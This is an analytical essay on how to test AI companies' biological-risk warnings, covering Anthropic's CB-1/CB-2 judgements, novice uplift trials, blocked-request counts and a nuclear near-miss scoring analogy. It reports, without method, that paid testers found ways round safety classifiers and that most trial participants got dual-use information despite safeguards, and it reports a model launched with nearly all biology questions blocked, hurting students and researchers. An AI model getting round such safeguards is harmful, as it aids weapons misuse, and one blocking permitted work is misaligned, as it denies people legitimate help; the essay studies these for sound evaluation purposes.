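Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Its wording about CB-1 has become firmer. Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but it judged that Mythos 5.1 has them, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

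The change matters for scoring the forecasts, because a good trial could show that "It could meaningfully help" was wrong, while almost no later finding could contradict "We could not rule it out."

### What a year and a half without an attack shows

Suppose attacks happen at a constant average rate of λ per year. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λT). The highest rate that is still compatible with seeing none, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

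e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3/T

| Years without an attack | 95% upper limit on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |

About a year and a half has passed since Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the record rules out an average of more than two attacks a year, but hardly anyone expected that many. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. It would take about 1,000 years without such an outbreak to show that the yearly rate was below 0.3%.

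Eighteen months without an attack barely helps to choose between realistic forecasts either. The chance of no attack in that time is 98.5% if the true rate is 1% a year and 99.85% if it is 0.1%, so the evidence favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.01.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely here because the models keep improving. And biological projects take time, so one that began with a 2025 model might not have led to an attack yet.

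### How safeguards hide a correct warning

An attack rate of 1% a year could be what remains of a much higher rate after safeguards. If attacks would otherwise happen once every five years and safeguards stop 95% of them, the rate falls from 20% a year to 1%. In that case the warning was right and the safeguards worked, but the public would most likely see no attack. The public would also most likely see none if the warning was baseless or if nobody had tried to carry one out.

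A company could tell these apart directly by removing the safeguards and waiting to see whether harm occurred, but no responsible company would do that. Models that anyone can download offer a partial comparison because users can remove their safeguards, but a year without observed harm from those models is just as uninformative as one from any other model.

It is more practical to split the forecast into factors and test each one:

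attacks per year = attempts per year × share that safeguards miss × chance that an attempt with the model's help succeeds

The factors aren't independent. People skilled enough to get around the safeguards are probably also more likely to succeed in the laboratory, so multiplying the averages would underestimate the risk. But the estimate of each factor can be wrong separately, and evidence about each is available without a disaster.

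| Component | What the 2025 ratings covered | How to test it without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard type | Help with biological weapons | Have experts review what people try to get from the model |
| Context | Novices using a model without the added safeguards | Study who gets past the safeguards |
| Probability | No estimate | Measure the three factors separately |
| Severity | "Severe" or "catastrophic" harm, with no estimate | Use records of past outbreaks; tests of AI add little |
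| Trajectory | OpenAI expected small gains to add up | Repeat the same trial with newer models |

### Trials with novices

The best evidence on the last factor comes from a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. These included Opus 4, one of the models that had prompted the warnings.

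The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted how many people would complete all three.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
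| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

All three groups of forecasters expected AI to help more than it did. The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, and the virologists did worst, though the groups were small.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%, which narrowly missed statistical significance). They were also more likely to reach each of the intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, with one exception out of 22. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, the team estimated an uplift of 1.4 times for a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

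The top of that range is just below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had considered acceptable. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic had scored written plans and this trial counted completed laboratory tasks. Still, it suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave an average novice less help than the level Anthropic had considered acceptable. The trial also didn't test getting materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project.

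AI helped novices much more in trials on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. So the large gains in knowledge are real, but they mostly didn't carry over to laboratory work in 2025. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

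The results had a modest effect on forecasts of catastrophe. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing them, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for estimates in case a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, and the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore only roughly double the perceived risk, because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

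### What blocked requests can show

Developers could learn about the first two factors from their own logs. Anthropic can estimate from its monitoring how often people get past the classifiers and how often the classifiers block legitimate questions. Before launch, outsiders paid to find weaknesses had found a few potentially effective ways round the classifiers, and Anthropic says it identified fixes for them. Both companies' launch reports came too early to include counts of what the safeguards later blocked.

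A simple count of blocked requests would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model gets 10 million biology questions, 10 of them from people planning harm. A filter that blocks 90% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the others would block 9 dangerous requests and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one block in 11,000 would be a real attempt.

The count also depends on how strict the filter is. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a dangerous request can look like ordinary research. A count from that period would mainly measure interest in biology. OpenAI reported that its hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but a stricter filter would block more even if users' behavior hadn't changed.

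The requests that safeguards miss matter more than the ones they block. In Zhang's trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work (work that could serve good or harmful ends), despite the models' safeguards. This suggests the safeguards may be letting harmful information through, although such information can be harmless and the participants were judging their own experience. A developer could publish more useful evidence by having experts grade a random sample of blocked and unblocked requests, then reporting how many people persisted and how far they got.

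### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have long had to judge a risk of accidents that almost never happen. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to learn from events that stopped short of damaging a reactor core. For each event, analysts take a risk model of the plant, mark as failed whatever really failed, and calculate the chance that everything else would have failed too:

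score = P(core damage | what actually happened)

Suppose a plant loses its outside power. It has two backup generators, each with a 3% chance of failing to start, and if both fail, there is a 10% chance that the crew can't restore power in time. If both generators were in working order, the score is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or about 1 in 11,000. If one was already broken, the score is 0.03 × 0.1, or about 1 in 330. Neither event ends in a meltdown, but the second was over 30 times as likely to.

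When equipment is out of order but nothing has set off an accident, the analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it added at least one in a million to that chance, and as a significant precursor if it added at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. There was no accident, but the NRC put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

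The idea suits AI in one respect, because OpenAI describes severe harm as a chain of steps with safeguards throughout. A reviewer could count how many barriers were left when an attempt stopped. They could then rate the attempt as minor if the user gave up after one refusal, and as serious if the user got past the refusals and the classifier and the company caught them only by reviewing logs the next day.

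The probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose log review misses one in ten people who get round a filter, and one in twenty of those missed would manage the laboratory work. The score is then 1 in 200, which the NRC would call significant. But most people who get round a filter are curious or testing it. If only one in a thousand intends harm, the score falls to 1 in 200,000. Nobody knows that fraction, and the NRC doesn't have to estimate intent when it scores a generator failure.

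Attackers, unlike equipment, also adapt. A person whom one company blocks can try another company's model, where the first company can't see them. NRC analysts have decades of data on how often pumps and generators break, plus event reports that plants must file. AI developers would do better to sort near misses into broad bands by the number of barriers left, and to use those bands to compare one year with the next. They shouldn't present the scores as probabilities of catastrophe.

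### Are the warnings too strong or too weak?

Some sceptics argue that models only repeat what people can already find by searching. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* records that OpenAI's Boaz Barak acknowledged this view when the company released ChatGPT agent. Zhang's results are good evidence against it when it comes to knowledge, because the comparison group also had the internet. The Active Site trial gives the sceptics more support on laboratory work.

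Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models now score far above human experts on most public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge. A low score on such a test could once show that a model was too weak to worry about, but almost every new model now passes, so the tests can't show how dangerous any of them is. Too much caution also does harm, because blocking nearly every biology question blocks students and medical researchers.

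Critics on the other side think the companies and researchers are testing the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent partly supported this, since they expected it to be most helpful to people with laboratory experience. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is therefore the more important one to check. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out how much that judgement depends on labour-intensive tests with people.

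It is hard to run such tests fast enough to keep up with new models. In an essay for the evaluation group METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers writes that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The organiser recommends a new trial every six months, and argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial proves they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop.

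That is a fair defence of the 2025 decisions. The trial suggests that Opus 4 gave novices less practical help than many experts feared, but Anthropic couldn't have known this in May 2025, and it had claimed only that it was unsure. The trial is much weaker evidence about Mythos 5.1, which is more than a year newer. Anthropic makes a firmer claim about that model, and repeating the trial with 2026 models would test it. The forecasters' median prediction for the repeat is that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks.
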